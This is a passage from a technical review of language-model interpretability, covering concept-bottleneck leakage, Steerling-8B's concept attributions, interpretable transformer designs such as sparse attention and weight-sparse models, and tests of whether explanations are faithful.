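*Nativeness* requires the variables in the explanation to be part of the computation that produces the output. The model computes its concept activations on the way to each prediction, but the residual weakens their role because it can cancel changes to them. If someone lowers an activation and then recalculates the residual from its definition, the output stays the same. The edit changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value. The earlier design had no residual that could cancel an edit, so it met this condition more convincingly.

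*Agreement* requires the explanation to predict what an intervention will do. If a concept contributes 0.3 to a logit, deleting it while holding everything else fixed lowers the logit by exactly 0.3. This follows from the algebra, but only for that kind of edit. To steer the model towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the residual stream in several earlier layers. The effect then passes through attention and feed-forward steps, so the sum at the end can't predict its size.

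*Validity* requires that training covered the kind of intervention in question. Steerling-8B did not meet this condition for steering at first. Near the end of the main training run, a language model rated steered text 1.07 out of 2 for containing the chosen concept and 0.97 for quality. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt instead gave a better balance of the two. Steering was particularly unreliable for less common concepts, and about a third never became active however strongly the researchers steered towards them.

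Mid-training therefore included four short phases of practice with steering. The ratings rose to 1.25 and 1.06, so steering was then about as good overall as prompting had been before mid-training.

Validity also matters for explanations in terms of input tokens. Steerling-8B was trained on many masked tokens, so masking a word is a more natural way to remove it than setting its embedding to zero. But Guide Labs uses integrated gradients, which adds up the effects of small changes along a line from the mask's embedding to the word's. The points in between are not the embeddings of any token, so training included only the two endpoints.

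*Interpretation* requires the descriptions to be accurate. Guide Labs showed nine people the words most typical of the chunks with a given label. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that they were incoherent or noisy. In a second test, on 34 concepts, people rated how well various names fitted the words. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, human labels 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the labels suit the training text. However, neither test checks whether the model's activations track the same concepts, and the unknown concepts have no descriptions to check.

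*Coverage* requires the explanation to account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction and to report the rest. Steerling-8B reports its residual, so it meets any threshold up to 0.876 on the company's metric. A reader who wants an explanation in words needs to know the share from known concepts alone, which the metric does not separate out.

Even a model that met all five conditions would leave most of its computation unexplained, and Guide Labs explicitly does not claim that the whole model is understandable. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The largest contributions to part of the answer come from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", and "Small Number Representations" is also in the top five. The list doesn't show how the transformer layers activated these concepts. Those layers hold about 96% of the parameters and are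 as opaque as those of any other language model. In Creel's terms, the concept module offers run transparency for the last step.

### Information behind the names

A concept's score can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem called leakage. Suppose two species both have black wings, but the encoder's scores for that concept are near 0.95 for one and near 0.85 for the other. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the label predictor can use the difference between them to tell the species apart.

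Espinosa Zarlenga uses mutual information, I(A; B), to distinguish two forms of leakage. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the label.

Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

A concept's representation has inter-concept leakage when it contains more information about another concept than the first concept's true value does, and task leakage when it contains more information about the label than that true value does. Researchers usually have to estimate leakage or test for it indirectly, because the representations are continuous and often have many dimensions.

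One test compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used pictures of clothing with eight broad concepts, such as "tops", which can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover. The true concepts allow an accuracy of at most 60%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 91.2%, almost as high as the 92.7% of a network with no bottleneck. When the researchers corrected the model's concept predictions, its accuracy fell to about 60%. Those predictions were already 96.7% accurate, so checking them would not have revealed that the model was using information beyond the concepts.

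Kalampalikis and colleagues then restricted which concepts could influence each class. "T-shirt", for example, could depend only on "tops". Accuracy fell to 57.3%, which suggests that most of the leaked information had passed through irrelevant concepts. When they restricted only the relationships among the concepts, accuracy stayed at 90.3%. However, a score below 60% doesn't prove that nothing leaks, since a model could use leaked information and still make enough mistakes to score below 60%.

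Steerling-8B is vulnerable to the same problem. Guide Labs acknowledges that training on predicted concepts can push extra information into the concepts' activations. During the main run, it reduced this risk by replacing the predicted concepts with the labelled ones at least half the time. It phased out this protection during mid-training so that the model would learn to work without labels. None of the four metrics measures leakage directly. The independence loss comes closest, but it compares the known part with the unknown part and cannot detect extra information in a known concept's activation.

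### Can leakage be harmless?

Most researchers have treated leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this approach makes concept models impractical, because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Formally, I(Y; X | C) > 0, meaning that the input X contains information about the label Y that the concepts C lack. A model that uses only the concepts loses that information.

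The proposed solution is *benign leakage*. Each representation Ĉᵢ has a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency means that the remainders hold the useful information that the concepts lack. Localisation means that a concept's information about the label stays in the part that users can correct. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the mistakes the model makes when every concept has its true value.

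The main test used 22 of the 112 bird concepts and gave the model 500 extra, unlabelled numbers. With the added loss, this model identified the species in 73.3% of cases, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra numbers. The two models detected the concepts about equally well. For each species, their label predictors shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights. Two runs of the model without extra numbers shared 4.5. Leaving out the added loss reduced the overlap between the models with and without extra numbers to 2.0.

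This is good evidence that a leaky model can make sensible use of its concepts, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its predictions, because 500 small weights can easily add up to more than five large ones. Most of the 26-point gain in accuracy must come from information that the 22 concepts don't contain.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse explaining a bird's species with explaining a model's prediction. The 22 concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but they can account for every prediction a leak-free label predictor makes, including its mistakes. The leaky model is more useful for identifying birds, but its explanations are less complete.

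### Corrections that make predictions worse

The defence also relies on users being able to correct the model safely. Its key experiments measured accuracy as users corrected more concepts, and the added loss applies when all of them are correct. In practice, a user may check only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, examined what happens when users correct only some of the concepts.

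They prove that benign leakage does not guarantee safe corrections. Correcting a concept can increase the average error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. This is because the two conditions describe what information the representations contain, while the harm depends on how the label predictor uses that information.

For example, suppose an encoder often mistakes dark grey wings for black ones, and the unlabelled numbers indicate when this has probably happened. The label predictor learns to treat "black" as "grey" in those cases. If a user changes "black" to "not black" but leaves the other numbers the same, the resulting combination is one that rarely occurred in training, so the label predictor's answer may get worse.

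Verghese and colleagues tested this on bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average loss at any point rose above its level before the first correction. They also trained some models with a further loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

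| Training | Harmful orders | Average of the worst increase in loss | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with all concepts correct | 91.2% | 0.0054 | 78.21% |
| The same, plus the loss for single corrections | 51.4% | 0.0004 | 78.11% |

The 91.2% figure is the share of orders with at least one harmful point, not the share of corrections that do harm. The increases were usually small, but they are averages over many photographs, so individual predictions may have been harmed more. With the extra loss, the increases almost disappeared, though about half of the orders still included a harmful point. Harm was more common when the chosen concepts left out more of the information needed to identify the species.

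These results come from image classifiers, but Steerling-8B has a similar structure. Its unknown concepts and residual hold information that the known concepts lack, and editing a known concept at the bottleneck leaves both unchanged. The exact sum correctly predicts how each logit will move, but it doesn't guarantee that the new answer will be better.

### Claims that survive leakage

Leakage, where a variable carries information its name doesn't describe, does not affect claims about how much the variable contributed to a prediction. If Steerling-8B assigns 0.3 of a logit to the variable called "sports", that variable did contribute 0.3. Guide Labs makes this point with a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. The number would still predict the effect of changing the variable, but the name would describe only part of what changed.

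Claims that people can control the model also remain justified, as long as someone has tested the particular kind of control. The steering ratings show that adding a concept's vector tends to produce text about that concept, even if the vector carries other information too. Claims about corrections need evidence from tests of the partial corrections that users will actually make.

The claim that a model reached its answer *because of* a named concept needs more support. For a classifier, accuracy above what the true concepts allow is a clear warning. For a model with an extra channel, developers should report how much of its performance comes from the named concepts alone. Kalampalikis and colleagues estimate this share as φ_c/(φ_c + φ_y), where φ_c is the importance of the concepts and φ_y is the importance of the extra channel. When this share is close to zero, correcting the concepts has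 no effect. Applying dropout to the extra channel raised the share, sometimes with a slight loss of accuracy. Adapting this measure to Steerling-8B would require grouping the unknown concepts with the residual.

Leakage is most damaging to claims that a model did *not* use some piece of information. A lending model with no concept for gender may still receive information about it through "sports", an unknown concept or the residual. As with attention maps, an auditor has to change the gender in each application and see whether the decisions change.

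## Transformers built with separate or sparse parts

The concept module in Steerling-8B makes the model's last step easier to read but leaves the layers before it opaque. Other researchers have redesigned the transformer layers themselves. Some designs keep different kinds of information apart, some remove most of the connections, and some limit the values an attention head can carry. Most of these models are very small, and most of the evidence for them comes from their designers.

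### A token stream that never changes

In the later layers of an ordinary transformer, a head that attends to a position may be reading information from other words. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, avoid this by splitting the residual stream in two. In their Late Fusion Architecture (LFA), a token stream T holds the original embeddings and never changes. A context stream E starts at zero and receives all the updates:

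E′ = E + Attn(Q, K, T) + MLP(T + E)

The queries Q and keys K depend on both streams, but the values come only from T. The model adds the streams together at the end to predict the next token.

LFA also has no learned value or output matrices, so each head copies its own slice of the original embeddings. If a head gives "key" a weight of 0.7 and "box" a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.7 times its slice of the "key" embedding and 0.3 times its slice of the "box" embedding. An attention map for this model therefore shows which words a head copied from, even in the last layer. It doesn't show why the head gave those words their weights, because the queries and keys also depend on the context stream.

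Kerce and Fox trained four six-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

| Model | Constraints | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 22.2 million | 1.811 |
| D-Cas | Fixed token stream | 21.2 million | 1.840 |
| LFA | The same, plus separate channels for each attention head | 18.5 million | 1.906 |
| CFM | The same, plus separate channels in the feed-forward layers | 13.4 million | 2.102 |

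LFA's loss is about 5% higher than the standard model's. It also has 17% fewer parameters, which may account for part of the difference.

To study position and meaning separately, Kerce and Fox used pairs such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it" and the same text with the nouns swapped. In both versions, "it" most plausibly refers to the key. They scored each head by how much its attention to the correct noun changed when the nouns were swapped. LFA had five high-scoring heads in its last two layers, while the standard model had one. They then suppressed the high-scoring heads in each model and measured the damage using Cohen's d, which divides the change in an average by the spread of the values. Cohen's d was −0.158 for LFA, −0.298 for the standard model and −0.672 for CFM.

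Kerce and Fox conclude that removing LFA's position heads does little "semantic damage." But they measured this damage on attention weights, as attention to the tool minus attention to the container, and did not test whether the model's predictions changed. In their headline comparison, LFA's effect is about a quarter as large as that of CFM, the most constrained model, but it is about half as large as the standard transformer's.

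Even on attention weights, LFA lost a larger share of its preference for the tool than CFM did. LFA's preference fell by 86%, from 0.0058 to 0.0008, while CFM's fell by 66%, from 0.0201 to 0.0068. LFA has the smaller d mainly because its preference was so weak at the start that it could not fall as far.

The heads' positions may also explain much of the result. Suppressing a head's output can change attention only in later layers. Five of the seven heads suppressed in LFA were in the last two layers, so they had few later attention weights to affect. In the standard model, two of the three suppressed heads were in the first two layers.

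The scores also don't clearly separate position from meaning. The LFA head that was best at finding the noun a pronoun refers to also had the second-highest position score, so it was among the heads Kerce and Fox suppressed as position trackers. It gave the correct noun the most attention in 48.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the best head in the standard model. The clearest benefit of LFA is therefore that we know what its heads copy from the design alone, without relying on these experiments.

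### Training every layer to predict

In a related design, Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tries to reduce the Hydra effect, in which other components compensate for an ablated one. The model has a fixed token stream and a learned gate that can turn each head down. It also makes a prediction after every layer, and training penalises errors in all of them:

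L = CE₅ + 0.1 Σ ((ℓ + 1)/6) CE_ℓ

CE_ℓ is the prediction loss after layer ℓ, and the sum runs over layers 0 to 4. The extra losses have small weights, rising from 0.017 for the first layer to 0.083 for the fifth. Kerce reasons that a layer trained to improve the prediction directly is less likely to rely on later layers to do so or to develop redundant backups. A control model has the same structure but is trained only on the final prediction.

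With supervision at every layer, 26% of predictions settled within the first two layers, compared with 5% in the control. This makes it easier to see when the model reaches an answer. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the control was not trained to make predictions from its intermediate states.

The main evidence comes from ablating two pairs of heads, which Kerce calls entity heads and anchor heads. The table shows the average change in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points.

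| Task | Test cases | Ablated heads | Supervised | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving capital letters | 8 | Entity | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Matching a pronoun's gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Winograd schemas | 50 | Entity | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

Winograd schemas are sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to requires general knowledge. The 23-fold ratio comes from this task, and the positive averages mean that ablation helped. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero (−0.38 to 3.12 for the supervised model and −0.12 to 0.23 for the control), so the ratio between the averages means very little.

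The capitalisation result is larger but is based on only eight cases, and a chart in the same paper shows the effect in the supervised model as −2.7 points instead of −11.4. The spread of the Winograd results is better evidence that individual predictions depended more on the ablated heads after supervision. The standard deviation was 6.32 points in the supervised model and 0.63 in the control.

It is less clear that supervision reduced compensation. All four heads are in the last layer, so only one feed-forward step after them could compensate for their removal. McGrath and colleagues had found much of the compensation in later layers, and there are none here. The control may instead use different heads for the same work. Kerce used the same head numbers in both models, but heads with the same number may not have the same function in two networks trained separately. In the control, ablating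 the entity heads reduced performance on the gender task by 3.3 points, more than ablating the anchor heads did in either model.

A stronger test would choose heads separately in each model, include earlier layers, and compare direct effects with total effects. Kerce also does not report how well either model predicts ordinary text, so it is unknown whether the method makes those predictions worse.

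### Attention with most of its connections removed

Both of these designs require training a new model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a finished one and train it further to use fewer attention connections, or edges. Softmax can make an attention weight tiny but never exactly zero, so they add a gate to each edge:

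[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)]V

Each entry of A is 0 or 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. A gate is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A closed gate blocks the edge completely.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates but requires the prediction loss, CE, to stay at or below a target τ. In practice, the model minimises

Σ E|A| + λ(CE − τ)

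where E|A| is the expected number of open gates in a layer. The multiplier λ rises when the loss is above the target and falls when it is below. Training therefore removes edges more aggressively when the model is predicting well and eases off when its predictions suffer.

Draye and colleagues set a target loss of 3.50 for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and had an original loss of 3.48. The finished model used 0.22% of its attention edges. For OLMo-7B, the target was 2.29 and the original loss was 2.25, and the finished model used 0.44% of its attention edges. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. The extra training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo on a single GPU.

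On a 64-token text, 0.22% is fewer than ten edges per head, so a typical head attends to nothing at most positions. This is possible because the model does not rescale the weights to sum to 1 after closing the gates, which also removes one reason for attention sinks. Attention to the first token, the usual sink, fell sharply after the first three layers and was close to zero from layer 5 on.

Draye and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of components that preserved 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, for example, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. The reduction in heads is more informative, since a model that starts with hundreds of times fewer edges will naturally have fewer in its circuits.

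Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, where a single link between features may pass through many heads. For the prompt *The opposite of "large" is*, five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small". In ordinary GPT-2, the same share took more than 40 heads. Features for "opposite" and "large" helped determine where the five heads attended, similar to what Kamath and colleagues had found for antonyms in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

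However, these simpler circuits belong to a new model. Draye and colleagues say they did not aim to preserve the original circuits and expect the computation to change. When they ranked heads by importance on two tasks, 40–50% of the top heads in sparse GPT-2 were also top heads in the original. For individual edges, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The sparse model is therefore more a replacement for the original than an explanation of it, and an account of how it finds an antonym is at best a hypothesis about how the original does so.

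This matters less if the developer deploys the sparse version, because the explanation then describes the system people use. But an auditor who receives a sparse copy of a deployed dense model is studying a different system, even if the two give nearly the same answers.

A closed gate, unlike a low attention weight, proves that the head did not read from that position. The model may still have used the word there, since an earlier layer may have copied the information to another position, as happened with the pronouns in Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers.

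### Weights that are mostly zero

Sparse attention leaves the contents of each message and the feed-forward layers as dense as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI went further and trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

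They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below 0.15 with every other component fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model of the same overall capability.

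The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early feed-forward layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value. At the end of the string, it therefore attends to the opening mark and copies a number whose sign determines which mark comes next. Both where the head attends and what it copies can be explained without a sparse autoencoder or transcoder.

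Gao and colleagues used a circuit for nested lists to predict the model's mistakes. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text to determine whether to write one closing bracket or two. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, so it looks less nested than the short flat list. The complete model did fail on longer lists, as predicted. Similarly capable dense models failed too, so the prediction is useful in practice but is weaker evidence for this particular circuit, since long lists may simply be hard for small models.

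Making the weights sparser at a fixed total size produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

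#### Do the small circuits describe the model?

The strongest objection is to the search for circuits. The LessWrong post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication on short English sentences, which again found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". That circuit reached more than 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible version with "he" and "she". If the search can find a circuit for behaviour that the model never learned, finding one for real behaviour is weaker evidence than it appears.

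Some circuits also worked differently from the full model. In one, a head attended equally to every word, although in the full model it attended strongly to the person's name. Another test trained the search only on sentences with two names of opposite genders, where the second name reveals the gender of the first. On new sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model chose the correct pronoun 81% of the time. Many of the circuits almost never did, probably because they worked out the first person's gender from the second name.

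One cause is layer normalisation. Removing most of a model makes the residual stream smaller, and the final normalisation step then amplifies whatever remains. A component that contributed little in the full model can therefore determine the answer in the circuit. When the replication held the normalisation at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

The replication replaced removed components with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which the post acknowledges may produce more faithful circuits. The post criticizes only the search method, not training with sparse weights. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged performance, which shows that the nodes matter, but not that they play the same role in the circuit as in the full model. The result for long lists avoids this problem because it comes from testing a prediction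 on the full model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. In the sparse models tested, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had interpretable roles, far more than in the dense models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. A missing connection needs no explanation, but counting the zeros guarantees a high total for any very sparse model, so the figure for nonzero weights is the better comparison.

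#### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Since sparse models are unlikely to replace the most capable ones, Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a "bridge" before every attention and feed-forward step. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back.

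The bridges are trained to translate accurately in both directions between the two models. Training also penalises any difference between the original dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

This is stricter than Draye and colleagues' method, which requires the sparse model to predict well but not to pass through the same intermediate states. If the bridges work, a researcher can find a feature in the sparse model, translate a change in that feature into the dense model, and check whether the dense model's behavior changes as expected. As with transcoders, the two models can still use different mechanisms between bridges even if they match at every bridge. Gao and colleagues describe their results with bridges as preliminary.

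### Value channels between 0 and 1

Weight sparsity simplifies a head's connections but doesn't give its values a fixed meaning. In an ordinary head, a value of 3.7 in one channel means nothing by itself, because the output matrix can rescale it or combine it with others. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, restricts every value to the range from 0 to 1:

V = σ(XW_V)

Each channel then acts as a detector whose value is 1 at tokens where a feature is present and 0 where it is absent. Suppose a channel detects place names and a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "York" and 0.2 to "the". The channel is 1 at "York" and 0 at "the", so the head's average is 0.8, the share of its attention that went to place names.

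Oskin calls this a membership head. A Boolean head instead computes two sets of detectors, A and B, and combines them:

V = [A ⊙ B ; A ⊙ (1 − B)]

The first half represents "A and B" and the second "A and not B". With A at 0.9 and B at 0.2, the values are 0.18 and 0.72. Both kinds of head have as many parameters as an ordinary head.

#### Why tying the output to words failed

Oskin first tried forcing each head's output to correspond directly to words in the vocabulary, so that anyone could read which words the head was promoting. But a head could reduce the loss slightly by always promoting common words such as "the" and "of", regardless of the text. The values collapsed to constants, so the output was readable but carried no information about the input.

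The successful designs limit what a head detects and leave the output matrix free. Limiting the values also makes it possible to train for sparsity. With ordinary values, halving every value and doubling the output matrix reduces a penalty on the values' size without changing the model's predictions. The output of σ can't shrink unless the detector turns off.

#### How readable the channels are

Oskin trained models with 125 million parameters, adding a sparsity penalty that pushes detectors towards 0 and a crispness penalty, v(1 − v), that pushes them towards either 0 or 1. A channel counts as "selective" if its values vary between tokens and are within 0.1 of 0 or 1 more than half the time. With the sparsity penalty alone, 44–62% of channels were selective across five designs. The best choice of penalties depended on the type of head. The table covers models in which every head had bounded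 values.

| Type of head | Sparsity only | Crispness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 44% | 46% | 59% |
| Boolean | 60% | 56% | 54% |

Membership heads benefited from both penalties, but Boolean heads did not, because "A and B" is already rare and pushing both detectors towards 0 can stop it from occurring.

A channel can meet the statistical test for being selective without anyone being able to name what it represents. Oskin estimates that about half of the selective channels have a clear meaning, such as economic topics or words for people. A Boolean head can also count as selective when its detectors are vague. If A and B are both 0.3, neither is clearly on or off, but their product is 0.09, which counts as clearly off. With the sparsity penalty alone, only about a third of the values of A and B were close to 0 or 1.

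Even so, the results suggest that attention heads can have clear meanings when they track content, not only when they track punctuation or position. In the deepest layers, 70–95% of channels were selective, and some of the named channels responded to content.

Oskin reports no measurable loss of quality after one pass through the training data, but the evidence is limited because each design had only one training run. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the ordinary model scored 25.4% and most of the others scored 22–27%. The model with only membership heads and the sparsity penalty scored lowest, at 21.4%. A model with nine membership heads and three ordinary heads in each layer failed to train because the ordinary heads' outputs grew out of control.

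#### Reading one prediction

Oskin then combined Boolean heads with feed-forward layers in which up to half of the units perform named logical operations. In these models, only 30–35% of the attention channels were selective, and most channels in the early layers were constant. Oskin suggests that the feed-forward layers were doing the simpler work instead.

Knowing which operation a unit performs is not enough to explain what it does. One model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The largest contributions to the logit for "worst" came from feed-forward units, including one that promotes superlatives and one that promotes negative words such as "not" and "less". These two units plausibly explain "worst", a superlative with a negative meaning. But the superlative unit computes "A and not B", where A and B both detect determiners (words such as "the"), and Oskin does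 not know why this combination should produce superlatives.

The example also relies on direct contributions to the logit, with no ablation to check that the units mattered. Oskin leaves to future work experiments such as editing a negation unit and measuring the effect. Results after a further pass through the training data also weaken the claim that readability doesn't reduce performance. The ordinary model's perplexity on LAMBADA, a measure of error where lower is better, fell to 78.1, while two of the combined models reached 94.6 and 98.2. With one run of each, chance could explain some of this gap, but it is too large to treat the models as equal.

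### Where, what and which part

These designs make different things readable, and each leaves something important out.

| Design | Easier to read | Still hard to read | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion Architecture | Which words a head copies | Why it chose them, and the feed-forward steps | 18.5 million parameters |
| Per-layer supervision | When a prediction forms | What each head carries | Six layers |
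| Sparse attention | Where information moves | What moves, and the feed-forward steps | 7 billion parameters |
| Sparse weights | Which part does what | How small circuits relate to the full model | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Bounded values | What a head carries | Why it reads where it does, and why combinations of detectors work | 125 million parameters |

The table also shows a problem of scale. Sparse attention works on by far the largest model, but it reveals only where information moves. The string-closing circuit explains much more, down to individual weights, but it comes from a type of model that takes a great deal of compute to scale. Expert routing is limited in a similar way to sparse attention because it records which parts ran but not what they computed.

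Combining designs could fill some of the gaps. For example, sparse attention with bounded values might show both which positions a head attended to and which features it carried from them. Draye and colleagues suggest combining their method with sparse weights, but the constraints may interfere with each other. Attention became less selective when Oskin added readable feed-forward layers, and the loss rose sharply when Kerce and Fox constrained both attention and the feed-forward layers.

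The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sparse model can still have features that respond to several unrelated things, so adding structure does not guarantee more meaningful parts. Of these designs, sparse attention is currently the most practical for someone who already has a large model, provided they deploy the sparse version instead of the original.

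## Tests that separate a true account from a convincing one

A readable design limits what a component can do, but someone still has to check each explanation of what it did, and many people don't. Of the explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 56% claimed to test faithfulness. They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 23.5% had not tested the faithfulness of their explanations or had assumed it. Nearly half said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

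The tests range from deleting a few words to proving a limit on the model's error. The stronger ones rule out more mistakes, but a false account can pass any of them.

### Keeping and deleting words

The simplest tests apply to explanations that pick out part of the input, called a rationale. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each answer, made two scores standard. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its answer on the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

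comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if the model's prediction depends on the words in the rationale, and the sufficiency score is close to zero if those words alone are enough to produce it.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a model that rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the probability is 0.72, a drop of 0.06, which is a good sufficiency score. Suppose that deleting only those two words gives 0.70, because "witty" still supports the same answer. Comprehensiveness is then only 0.08, although both words clearly favour the answer. Duplicate evidence hides a word's importance, just as backup heads hide a head's importance in the Hydra effect.

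Both scores also depend on how the model handles text unlike its training data. "Gorgeous seductive" is not a sentence, so the probability might change because the text is odd and not because evidence is missing. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how much of a score comes from the odd text. Basu and Chakraborty point out that a sufficiency score of 0.62 might be noise.

### Comparison with chance

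Their solution is to compare the rationale with random sets of words of the same size, using the same method of removal. The random texts are about as unnatural as the rationale, so the oddness should affect both. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the rationale beats, and the p-value is

p = (1 + random sets that do at least as well) / (1 + all random sets)

In the film example, the rationale might beat 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. Basu and Chakraborty call this strong evidence of faithfulness, but the formula gives p = 5/51, or about 0.10. For a single text, 50 random sets are too few for firm conclusions.

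Averages over many texts are more reliable than single examples, but they can still depend on how words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of words ranked highest by attention or by gradients, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with text from other examples. For Llama 3.2 on a sentence inference task, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Deletion alone would have made the explanation look faithful, even though it did worse than chance with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%, and this agreement is much better evidence that the explanation is faithful.

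Neither deletion nor replacement is always stricter. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting four-fifths of a review damages it badly.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these "anti-faithful", but only two were below 40%, so most look uninformative rather than misleading. Some individual failures were severe, as in the film example, where gradients selected "a" and "movie", which lost to every random set.

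In three of the models, the win rate had almost no correlation (absolute value below 0.04) with how well the rationale matched the words people had marked. This result comes from a single dataset, but it supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that agreement with human annotations measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

A different control randomises the model instead of the explanation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, recall that Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that a popular class of methods for highlighting pixels gave similar results whether or not the model had been trained, so the highlights can't describe what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings, sparse autoencoders fitted to transformers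 with random weights scored much like those fitted to trained transformers. A random network still passes on information about which words are present, so some of its directions will respond to recognisable words.

### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. In two versions, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third, they let the decoder train, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

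The table shows results for one type of SAE trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most relevant feature identifies a concept such as a review's sentiment, and guessing would score about 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

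| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
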